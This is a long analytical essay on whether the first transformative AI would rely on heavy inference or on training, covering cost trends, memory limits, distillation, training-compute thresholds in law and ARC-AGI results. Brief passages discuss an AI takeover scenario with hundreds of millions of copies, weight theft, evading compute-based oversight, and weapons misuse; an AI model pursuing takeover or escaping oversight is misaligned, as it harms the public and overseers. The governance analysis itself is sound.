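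The size of the yearly fall is uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla estimates a median of 73-fold for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score. Weighting the estimates by their precision gives about 32,000-fold, mostly because o1 was so expensive, and leaving out the affected group of models lowers that to 27-fold. Given this variation, a five- to tenfold fall per year is a safer assumption.

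The time until a system costs less than a person is

waiting time in years = log(current cost ÷ human cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

The table applies this to the drug-trial analysis, with the higher estimate of its cost.

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait at 100 times the ordinary budget ($6,000) | Wait at 1,000 times ($60,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 8 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 18 months |
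| 73-fold | 3 months | 10 months |

These waits are about as long as the head start that heavy inference gives. In the earlier examples, a thousandfold budget put the weaker model 6 to 20 months ahead of a model that could do the same work in ordinary use. If costs fall tenfold a year, the weaker system would become cheaper than people after 18 months. That is two months before the better model arrives in the most favourable case, and after it arrives in the others. The two dates are also linked, because better models are part of why costs fall. So heavy inference may give almost no lead for ordinary employment, even if it gives a long one for research.

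The fall in cost could also slow down. Epoch AI suspects that a model below some size can't be a good general agent however well it is trained, and says that heavily distilled models (small models trained on a larger one's outputs) seem more brittle. These models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which may exaggerate how fast the cost is falling.

### Why a developer would split compute about equally

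The price of a job also depends on how much the developer spent on training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that total training compute and total inference compute should be similar in size. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving customers, and that ten times the training compute would allow answers of the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute. The larger training run would then reduce the total from 101 units to 10 + 10 = 20.

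The general rule follows from the exchange rate, r. T is again training compute, but I is now the inference compute over the model's whole life. Equal performance means that I is proportional to T^(−r), and the sum T + I is smallest when

T = r × I

The best split of compute between training and inference is half and half at a rate of 1, and 60% training at a rate of 1.5. One total would be more than ten times the other only if the rate were above 10 or below 0.1, and no published estimate for a typical task is close to either value.

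The argument only requires that developers can trade training compute for inference compute near their current choices, not over many orders of magnitude. But it assumes that they can predict demand and that a unit of compute costs the same in either use. Epoch AI acknowledges that inference may be more limited by memory, and that compute bought later is cheaper. The rule would most plausibly fail if developers ran out of ways to save inference compute. Serving customers could then use most of their total compute, however much they used for training.

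An equal split of total compute can still leave little inference for each task. If the model does Q jobs in its lifetime, the rule gives each one T ÷ (r × Q). With PaLM's training compute as T and a rate r of 1.5, a billion jobs would get about 1,600 tokens each, while a million jobs would get 1.6 million each, equivalent to several weeks of human work. A company with a mass market should therefore train more and keep each answer short, while a laboratory with a handful of very important problems should train less and use more inference on each, until extra inference stops helping.

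### Memory, long contexts and time

FLOP are a poor guide to how fast a model can run. To generate each token, a chip must fetch all the parameters in use from its memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 70 gigabytes. *AI Hardware Memory Systems SRAM vs DRAM Inference Architecture*, on an engineer's personal site, estimates that the chip spends 99% of this step waiting for data. If its memory delivers five terabytes a second, each fetch takes 14 milliseconds, so the chip can generate at most about 70 tokens a second in any one conversation.

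Providers get round this by generating the next token for many conversations each time they fetch the parameters. This suits repeated attempts, because hundreds of copies working on the same problem can share each fetch. A single chain of reasoning can share fetches with other customers' work, but it still has to generate its own tokens one after another.

Each conversation also needs its own memory. The chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token (the KV cache) to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the length of the text. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, long conversations fill the fast memory next to the chip, forcing operators to move part of the cache to slower memory or disks.

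Reading a long text also takes more computation per token. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises tests in which the time two GPT-5.6 models took to begin an answer grew with the square of the text's length, which means that doubling the text eventually quadruples the wait. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the time grew almost in proportion to the length.

Suppose, for example, that after 100,000 tokens, looking back over the text costs as much per token as everything else the model does, and that this cost grows in proportion to length. One chain of a million tokens then costs four times as much as ten separate chains of 100,000. Ten times the budget may therefore buy much less than ten times as much continuous thought.

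There is also a limit to how much speed a developer can buy. The AI in the earlier example, which needs 4.3 billion tokens for a week's work, would take about 500 days to generate them in a single chain at 100 tokens a second. If 90% of those tokens can be split among parallel copies and the rest must be generated in sequence, the job still takes at least 50 days, however many chips the developer has. Chips that keep parameters in faster on-chip memory would reduce that time, but they wouldn't shorten a battery test or a clinical trial.

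Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that systems reaching human level through heavy inference could be slower than people. A hundredfold increase in inference can mean running a hundredth as many copies, or running the copies at a hundredth of the speed. Total output is the same either way, but the slower copies are much less useful in an emergency.

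### How much inference the world's chips can supply

The capacity of AI chips to run agents has grown faster than their raw computing power. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of all AI chips sold so far to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The figures differ because the first uses an index, introduced in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

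A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains that the index assumes each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its older H200. When Epoch tested the GB300 on a real model, Kimi K3, the chip's throughput was about half what the index predicted. Growth should also slow, because moving to Nvidia's next platform multiplies capacity by about 2.2 instead of eight.

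So the supply of inference might grow severalfold a year, which is useful but small compared with a thousandfold multiplier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If it took 1,000 agents to do one person's work, they could do the work of 33,000 to 171,000 people. We also can't yet assume that one agent equals one worker. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Epoch tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee.

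An inference-heavy system would compete with existing customers for chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, and expected a shortage to affect agents with long contexts in particular. Customers who were willing to would then pay more for the best models, while the rest moved to smaller ones. A shortage would therefore make the most inference-heavy work more expensive just when the first transformative system might need it, even as the underlying technology got cheaper.

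Increasing the supply of AI chips depends on a few components. High-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of this memory in 2025, and more than 90% of the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor. A company that found a way to do human-level research with a thousand times more inference therefore couldn't quickly order enough hardware to run it widely.

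### Who could use the first system

If the first human-level system depended on heavy inference, it would have less immediate effect. In the usual scenario, a developer finishes training and uses the same chips to run millions of copies, whose profits pay for more chips. Ord calculates that using a hundred times as much inference per task would leave enough compute for only 1% as many tasks. The system might cost more than the people it could replace, leaving no profit to reinvest. Governments could then see it demonstrated, and safety researchers could study it, before it had much effect on the economy.

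Kidd makes a similar point in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, written soon after OpenAI announced o3. In one well-known AI takeover scenario, a developer runs several hundred million copies of the first human-level AI on the compute that trained it. Kidd thought this much less plausible if such systems cost about 1,000 times more to run than expected, as o3's cost of around $3,000 for a single puzzle suggested. But he also said inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same puzzle would cost $30 after two years, so the period with few copies could be short.

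Access would depend much more on money if the system relied on heavy inference. A bank can pay for more inference and get better answers than a small business, whereas both get nearly the same quality from a model that performs well in ordinary use. Ord notes that OpenAI already charges ten times as much for the version that uses the most inference.

Separate attempts can run in many data centres, though, whereas training works best with all the chips in one. Ord therefore expects heavy inference to reduce the need for giant sites and perhaps leave more room for smaller companies. Heavy inference would also be harder for a government to detect by watching the largest data centres. A group would still need a great many chips in total, so this would help companies that can rent capacity in several countries more than it helps anyone who can't afford it.

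### Stolen models and training thresholds

Stealing a model's weights (its parameters) saves the thief the cost of training but not of inference. Ord argues that if most of the expense of using the model is inference, the theft is worth less to anyone who wants to use it on a large scale. Models whose weights anyone can download would be less useful for the same reason.

Kidd adds that a model that relies on inference could have fewer parameters, which would make it easier to steal. Some proposals would protect weights by limiting how much data can leave a data centre, and a smaller file fits under the limit more easily. He still thinks the overall risk would fall, because terrorists would struggle to pay for much output, and a state that stole a model would be at a disadvantage against a state with more chips.

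That is much less reassuring if the thief has only one question. In the example above, a thousandfold budget for a week's work cost $60,000, which a small organisation could easily afford. Ord makes this exception himself, because someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good performance on only a few tasks, and heavy inference lets more models provide it.

Laws that use training compute to decide which models need oversight have a related weakness. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and California's law of 2025 uses 10^26. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's report, gives a rule of thumb for comparing models:

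effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would be below both thresholds, even though it would match models trained with compute well above them.

The factor of 0.7 corresponds to an exchange rate of about 1.4, which is consistent with the measurements, but applying it across four OOMs is doubtful. Villalobos and Atkinson expected extra inference to save only about one OOM of training on most language tasks, which would take the same model to about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain workable because extra inference stops helping, though he thinks they should allow for the gain. MIRI's proposed treaty leaves more room for this gain, since it would prohibit training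 runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22.

In February 2025 Ord wrote that inference scaling could "derail" governance based on training thresholds, but by October he said only that it could complicate such governance, since the most capable models would probably still be those with the most training. He suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to use large inference budgets, or rules based on what a model can do when tested with such a budget. Counting inference toward the existing threshold is harder, because a model's training is finished when it goes on sale but the amount of inference depends on each customer.

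### When the laboratory is the main user

All this assumes that the developer sells the system. In a comment on Kidd's essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a high running cost is a reason not to sell it. A developer could keep the expensive model private and use its output to train the next one, which might reach the same level with a tenth of the inference. It could repeat this until the model was cheap to run. On this view, few customers need slightly better answers enough to pay far more for them, but a laboratory does if those answers help it build a better model.

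Customers would then never see the inference-heavy stage. They would see a strong model at an ordinary price, and might reasonably conclude that the first transformative AI was a single trained model. The developer would still have had only a few copies running at first, but it could have used them all for AI research, the use most likely to remain worthwhile at a high price.

Ord takes this possibility seriously, although he doubts that it will work easily for language models. If it did work, governments would lose the period in which they could watch an expensive system before a cheap one arrived. The inference would count toward training thresholds because it happens during training, but the EU's rules require oversight only when the developer puts the model on the European market. Ord therefore thinks it would be very valuable to make companies disclose what their internal systems can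 do and their near-term plans for improving them.

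## How the gains from inference are trained into the next model

A laboratory that trains its next model on the output of an expensive system repeats a few steps. For the drug-trial analysis, they might be:

1. Run the model thousands of times on each of many past trials.
2. Keep the analyses that pass the checks.
3. Train the model on those analyses, so that it's more likely to produce a good one at the first attempt.
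4. Run the improved model thousands of times on harder trials, and continue from step 2.

Repeating the steps can achieve more than making more attempts with the same model. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it needs about 23,000 attempts for a 90% chance of solving it. If two rounds of training on solutions to easier problems each make the model ten times as likely to solve this one, it needs only about 230. But if nothing it learns from the easier problems carries over, it still needs about 23,000.

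### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how it learned the game from only the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network could play alone by choosing the most probable move, but in training the program used it to guide a search with 1,600 simulations before each move. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice because it examined what might happen next.

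The program played against itself, and DeepMind trained the network on the results by minimising

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large parameters

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of z, π is the search's probability for each move, and p is the network's. The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the second trains it to choose the moves the search would choose. A better network then made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

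The first version overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. Ord calculates that this involved about 1,160 rounds of search and training. The table gives the final strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Search before each move | Elo rating |
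|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

The network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 and ran its search on 176 graphics chips. So a single pass through the new network could nearly match play that had required heavy inference two years earlier.

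But the network alone never became as strong as the network with search. By the usual Elo formula, it would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. A smaller network with search passed AlphaGo Lee's level in a day and a half, while the larger network without search was still well below it after 40 days. If AlphaGo Lee's strength had been the threshold, the inference-heavy system would have crossed it first, and the single network might never have done so.

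### The general form of the idea

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, presents AlphaGo Zero as an example of a more general method. It calls a weak model many times to reach a better decision than one call would give (amplification), then trains the model to make that decision directly (distillation). The calls form a tree search in Go, while in a question-answering system some calls could split a question into parts and others could answer those parts.

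*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes this process for a human expert assisted by copies of a model. The expert breaks a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer without help. At first the model is useless, so the expert can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the expert can use it to answer the subquestions of slightly harder ones. If this continues, the model comes to approximate a very large team of experts who divide up the work.

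The method is meant for tasks that are hard to score, such as setting economic policy. AlphaGo Zero could learn from who won each game, but this method relies only on the expert's judgement about how to divide a question and combine the answers. A commenter on Christiano's 2017 post pointed out that training is much safer in Go for this reason, because even a badly played game has a winner, and that result keeps the network's predictions tied to real outcomes.

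Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program took the expert's place. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. But the researchers chose tasks that a program could split, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could split up a real research project.

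### Making long reasoning cheaper

Reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers is already a form of this loop, since the model generates many attempts and training favours the ones that pass. This improves the model, but it often also lengthens its chains of reasoning, so each answer takes more compute. To reduce that compute, a developer can train a smaller model to write similar chains, or train a model to reach the same answers with less reasoning.

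DeepSeek trained six existing models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples selected with the help of its larger model, R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that, according to DeepSeek, these six did better than small models that DeepSeek trained directly with RL. R1 had apparently learned ways of reasoning that the small models couldn't easily learn by trial and error. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. The smallest of the six therefore needs about a twenty-fifth of R1's compute per token, but the largest uses all of its 70 billion parameters and needs nearly twice as much as R1. All six still write out long chains of reasoning.

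The training data was also small. A commenter on *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, estimated it at one to ten billion tokens, less than 0.1% of what developers typically use for pre-training.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using R1's output to teach V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, to check and reconsider its work. It claims that V3 then had the best mathematics scores among models that don't reason at length. A developer can go further and edit the reasoning before training on it. Willison (2025) quotes Gwern Branwen's suggestion that, when o1 eventually reaches the right answer, OpenAI can delete the dead ends and train a later model on what remains. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to train o3.

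A model that only sees perfect solutions gets no practice at recovering from its mistakes, so some researchers keep the dead ends. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model debate a problem, then favoured the reasoning in which a copy made an error and later corrected it.

### How much of the gain survives

*AgentArk* is also a fairly direct test of whether one model can replace a group. Luo and colleagues usually had five copies of a model debate, then trained single models on the successful reasoning. Over 120 experiments, this raised the single model's accuracy by 4.8%, leaving it slightly behind the debating group. The average gain was 4–6% on tasks like those in training but only 1–3% on others. Scores improved least on a medical exam that depends heavily on factual knowledge.

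In most of these experiments the debaters were copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, while the models that learned from them had at most 8 billion. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating a bigger model rather than from the debate.

Developers now also use distillation to combine the skills of several models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first used RL to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then distilled more than ten of them into a single model. The new model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. The quantity to minimise is

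Σ wᵢ × D(new model, specialist i)

where D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and wᵢ is the weight given to each specialist. Because the new model writes the answers, it gets corrections on the mistakes it actually makes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same procedure with twelve specialists, including ones for coding and office work.

The reported losses are small. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the combined model reached at least 98.9% of the relevant specialist's score on every capability. Simply averaging the models' parameters worked much worse, recovering only about a third of the specialist's gain on several capabilities. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), the distilled model beat its specialist in 12 of 27 comparisons, and more training data caused very little loss outside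 the specialist's field.

A figure like 98.9% overstates how much of the gain is kept, because it is a share of the whole score. If a specialist raises the score from 75 to 80, a model that keeps 98.9% of the specialist's score gets 79.1, which is 82% of the gain. More importantly, running a specialist takes about as much compute as running the model that replaces it, so these results show that one model can absorb the skills of several specialists, but not that it can absorb the effect of a thousandfold inference budget.

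Skills trained in one subject can carry over to some others. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combines a teacher's guidance with RL on mathematics. With this method, one of the three models tested averaged 40.0 across its benchmarks, compared with 36.9 with RL alone and 35.3 with distillation alone. The method also improved programming, but programming, like mathematics, has answers that are easy to check. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compared R1 with V3 and found that the largest gains from R1's training were in science, technology and mathematics. We can infer little from these results about management or negotiation.

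### Why the expensive stage may be short

If distillation works well, a developer with many similar jobs has a strong reason to stop using a system that needs heavy inference. Suppose the system needs 1,000 ordinary runs per job, and the developer wants 10,000 finished jobs as training data. Generating them takes 10 million runs. Training on the data once adds only about 30,000 runs' worth of compute, because training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it. If the new model can do each job in a single run, it saves 999 runs per job, and the developer recovers the compute after about 10,000 more jobs.

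A company with a million drug trials to analyse would therefore train a new model as soon as it could. Someone with a single hard research question wouldn't, and might not have enough solved examples to train on anyway. So the inference-heavy stage should end sooner for ordinary jobs than for unusual research.

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson described a similar sequence, in which the first AI that can automate AI research might need a thousand forward passes to match one second of a researcher's work, and later systems would need only a few. Ord thinks each round of amplification and distillation could take much less time than the gap between major pre-training runs, so a language model might improve a lot quickly. But he also warned in 2025 that the rounds could take too long, need a larger model each time, or require years of engineering. Developers clearly distil models now, but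 a few rounds of distillation fall far short of the thousand that AlphaGo Zero went through.

Distillation can remove wasted steps and failed attempts, but it can't remove steps the problem requires, such as tracking the five cups through 10,000 swaps. If the first transformative system depends on that kind of reasoning, its successor will also have to reason at length, although each step may take less compute.

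### Which compute counts as training

The old model uses inference compute for the 10 million runs in the last example. Once the developer trains the new model on the results, that compute is part of what it took to make the new model. Ord therefore counts inference used during training as training compute.

If each job takes a person a week, 10 million runs of the weaker model use 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP that Google used to train PaLM. Together, the two would bring the new model's training compute to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of it spent running the weaker model. The result would still be a single trained model that does the job with the ordinary amount of inference compute.

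The ordinary-budget test can still classify both systems if we apply it to each one when it first works. If the expensive system could already transform the economy, heavy inference came first, even if a model trained on its outputs replaced it a month later. If its outputs were only good enough to train the next model, that model came first. AlphaGo Zero's early searches, for example, were good enough to train on because they were better than the network's own choices, but they were still weak by human standards.

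Measured exchange rates have a similar problem. The training compute recorded for a small model distilled from R1 may leave out the compute DeepSeek used to train and run R1. The small model then seems to achieve a lot with little training, even though some of its ability came from a much larger model. Someone comparing two such models may credit longer reasoning with some gains that came from R1's training.

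### What stops the loop

An imperfect checker does lasting damage if its mistakes go into the training data. In the earlier example, a model is right once in 1,000 attempts and the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted answers are correct. If a new model learned to reproduce those answers perfectly, the developer would see it pass every check, but only about 9% of its answers would be correct, up from 0.1%. A second round with the same checker would add nothing, because the checker accepts every remaining mistake.

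*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey, finds that the strongest results come from the most reliable checks. Proof checkers rank highest, followed by models trained as judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer ranks near the bottom. The survey calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. In one experiment it cites, models criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, which suggests they were mostly rewording the same answers. A single outside check in the third round got them to make progress again.

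Even with a perfect checker, the loop doesn't keep improving the model indefinitely. *OptProver* (2026) trains a model on its own formal proofs, so false successes aren't the problem, but the gains still shrank with each round. The remaining problems were hard and had long proofs, in which one mistake ruins the whole attempt.

In other experiments, the gains levelled off almost at once. In *EvoCoT* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 63.6 to 66.7 after two rounds and didn't improve in the third. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51.2 to 53.5 and then slipped to 52.9, while a weaker 8-billion-parameter model started getting worse after the first round. *Better, Faster* (2026) found that two standard methods of self-training first improved models and then made them worse over five rounds, possibly because the models trained too much on problems that were easy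 to learn. Collecting more hard examples prevented the decline, although the gains still shrank. All of these models are small, and larger ones may keep improving for more rounds.

The loop can also reduce the variety of answers it depends on. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), self-training made models more likely to succeed within a few attempts but slightly less likely to succeed within many, because their answers became more alike. The next round then has fewer unusual answers to select from, and a hard problem may require one.

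Go avoids much of this because self-play supplies a stronger opponent after every round, and the rules always determine the winner. Mathematics and programming are the closest to Go, since developers can generate new problems and check the answers automatically. Ord thinks the loop may produce superhuman ability in a few such fields but not in others. In that case, a single model could take over the work that is easy to check, while the rest would still need heavy inference or people.

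## What AI results from 2024 to late 2026 show

No AI system had transformed the economy by November 2026, so we can test the two answers only on lower thresholds, such as a score on a hard benchmark. For each threshold, the table gives the first system to reach it, how much inference that system used, and when a model in ordinary use also reached it.

| Threshold | First system to reach it | Inference used | First match in ordinary use | Lag |
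|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 43% | GPT-4o with a search program, June 2024 | 2,048 programs per puzzle | o3, April 2025 | 10 months |
| ARC-AGI-1, 75% | Preview of o3, December 2024 | $26 per puzzle | Gemini 3 Pro at $0.49, November 2025 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-1, 87.5% | Preview of o3, December 2024 | $4,560 per puzzle | Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52, February 2026 | 14 months at most |
| ARC-AGI-2, 73% | Three companies' models combined, December 2025 | $39 per puzzle | Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.96, February 2026 | 2 months |
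| Mathematics olympiad, silver medal | AlphaProof, July 2024 | Up to three days per problem | Unclear | At least a year |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 31% | GPT-5.2 Pro, early 2026 | Undisclosed | GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, by June 2026 | About 5 months at most |
| ARC-AGI-3, over 95% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Ordinary | The same model | None |

Heavy inference came first in every case except ARC-AGI-3, where Astra needed no extra reasoning once its scaffold preserved its memory, and no weaker model had come close. Elsewhere, trained models took about a year or less to match the result without heavy inference, where the lag is clear.

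### Searching for programs with GPT-4o

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, but GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, solved only 5% of the hidden test puzzles with one attempt at each.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, scored far higher with the same model, GPT-4o, by having it write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, running them all on the example pairs, and selecting from those that worked. His verified score was 43%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

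GPT-4o's results on ARC-AGI are the clearest case for heavy inference, because the model stayed the same while its inference budget rose more than a thousandfold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes accuracy rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a score of 85% would take about 100 million programs per puzzle and cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles, or tens of thousands per puzzle. Gaining another 42 points would therefore take 4.7 more orders of magnitude of inference, or a tenfold increase for every nine points. GPT-4o might have reached 85% long before any model could do so in ordinary use, but only at that price.

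The puzzles also suit this method unusually well. Running a program on the examples takes little compute and rejects most wrong attempts, although *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) notes that a program can reproduce every example and still fail on the new grid. The entries to a 2020 contest searched for programs by brute force, without a language model, and combining them all would have solved 49% of another hidden set. Some of Greenblatt's 43% may therefore reflect how well search works on these puzzles more than GPT-4o's contribution.

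### The preview of o3

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, try an early version of o3 at two compute budgets (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

| Samples per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

The larger budget used 172 times the compute and roughly halved the share of puzzles the model got wrong. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, less than the model cost at either budget. Fourteen months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% at about a nine-thousandth of the larger budget's cost, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in thezvi's blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

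The dollar figures are uncertain because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize has had to price its tokens at the rates of other OpenAI models, and it has twice changed the price list it uses. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), gives $200 per puzzle for the run that ARC Prize now lists at $26.

OpenAI had also trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, which gave it an advantage unrelated to inference. The o3 released to customers in April 2025 was a different model and scored much lower. So the 11-month lag at 75% compares an unreleased, specially prepared model with a publicly available one.

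ARC Prize wrote at the time that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute. But by its own estimate for Greenblatt's method, GPT-4o could have come close with 100 million programs per puzzle. Both claims can be true if the first means that nobody could afford it. On that reading, o3's training made the hard puzzles several times cheaper to solve, but may not have made any of them solvable for the first time. The estimate extrapolates a long way, though, and scores could have levelled off well before 85%.

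### Three companies' models in one system

ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles than ARC-AGI-1 in the same format, and its designers tried to make them resistant to brute-force search. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some calls give the model the grids as text, some give it a picture of them, and others ask it to write a program. Three more calls to GPT-5.2 then compare the reasoning behind all the answers and choose the two most promising, since the rules allow two guesses.

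The judges matter because the most common answer is often wrong on the hardest puzzles. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, they found seven more correct answers than a majority vote would have, for 13% of the total cost. Scores on the hidden puzzles were:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 43.3% | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
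| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |

Raising GPT-5.2 from high to extra-high effort added almost ten points for 51 cents. Switching to the Pro version added about one point for another $14. Land's system then added 19 points for $23 more, so how a system uses its extra inference can matter more than the amount. Some of that gain must come from combining three companies' models, which one model can't reproduce by running longer.

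Land's cost figures are probably too high. In the public run, 84% of requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits and server errors, and he suspects that retries inflated the official figure too. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq, a company that builds scaffolds, claimed a score of 75% on the public puzzles using GPT-5.2, for under $8 per puzzle.

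Land submitted his system on 15 December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its predecessor had scored 31.1%, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, so one new release raised the score by more than the 29 answers and three judges had raised GPT-5.2's. Land had expected the gap between systems like his and single models to narrow.

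Later scaffolds may have kept a longer lead. IntuitionLabs, a vendor's website, lists two at 95.1% and 97.9%, with no indication of which puzzles they solved. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table, no model released between October and 20 November 2026 scored higher than GPT-6.2, which reached 95.8% in November. If the scaffolds' scores held on the hidden puzzles, the one listed at 97.9% would still be ahead of GPT-6.2.

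### Why the leads were so short

We can compare these lags with the lead-time formula. With an exchange rate of 1.5 and effective training compute growing fifteenfold a year, the formula gives the following leads from extra inference.

| Case | Extra inference | Lead by the formula | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from one attempt to 2,048 programs | 3.3 OOMs | 22 months | 10 months |
| o3 preview, from 6 samples to 1,024 | 2.2 OOMs | 15 months | 3 months or less |
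| Land's system, compared with GPT-5.2 | 1.3 OOMs | 9 months | 2 months |

A model in ordinary use matched the o3 preview's six-sample score after 11 months, and by 14 months had passed the score the preview got with more inference. The extra inference therefore accounts for at most three months of the preview's lead. The rest came from whatever made the preview so good with six samples.

Every lead was less than half what the formula gives. Extra inference may have replaced less training than a rate of 1.5 implies. That would be expected for o3 and Land's system, since neither had a perfect way to pick the right answer. Or models may have improved at these puzzles faster than fifteenfold a year.

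Some evidence supports the second explanation. The puzzles became famous, and by the end of 2024 researchers had published 400,000 similar ones to train on. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a network with 7 million parameters that scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly more than GPT-4o scored with 2,048 programs. If a network that small can do this, training aimed at a particular kind of puzzle can replace both a large general model and heavy inference. Aiming training at all of a profession's work would be much harder, so heavy inference might keep its lead for longer there.

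Three cases are too few to show which explanation is right. The lags also depend on release dates. For example, Land's lead would have been months longer if Google had released its model in the summer.

### How far long reasoning takes a small model

Longer reasoning nearly doubled a small model's score on ARC-AGI-2 but still left it about 50 points behind the leading models. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* cites ARC Prize's tests of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which scored 22.8% at low effort and 42.4% at its extra-high setting. The higher score cost $0.45 per puzzle and beat what Claude Opus 4.5 had scored a year earlier at $2.40 per puzzle. The leading models of November 2026 score over 90%.

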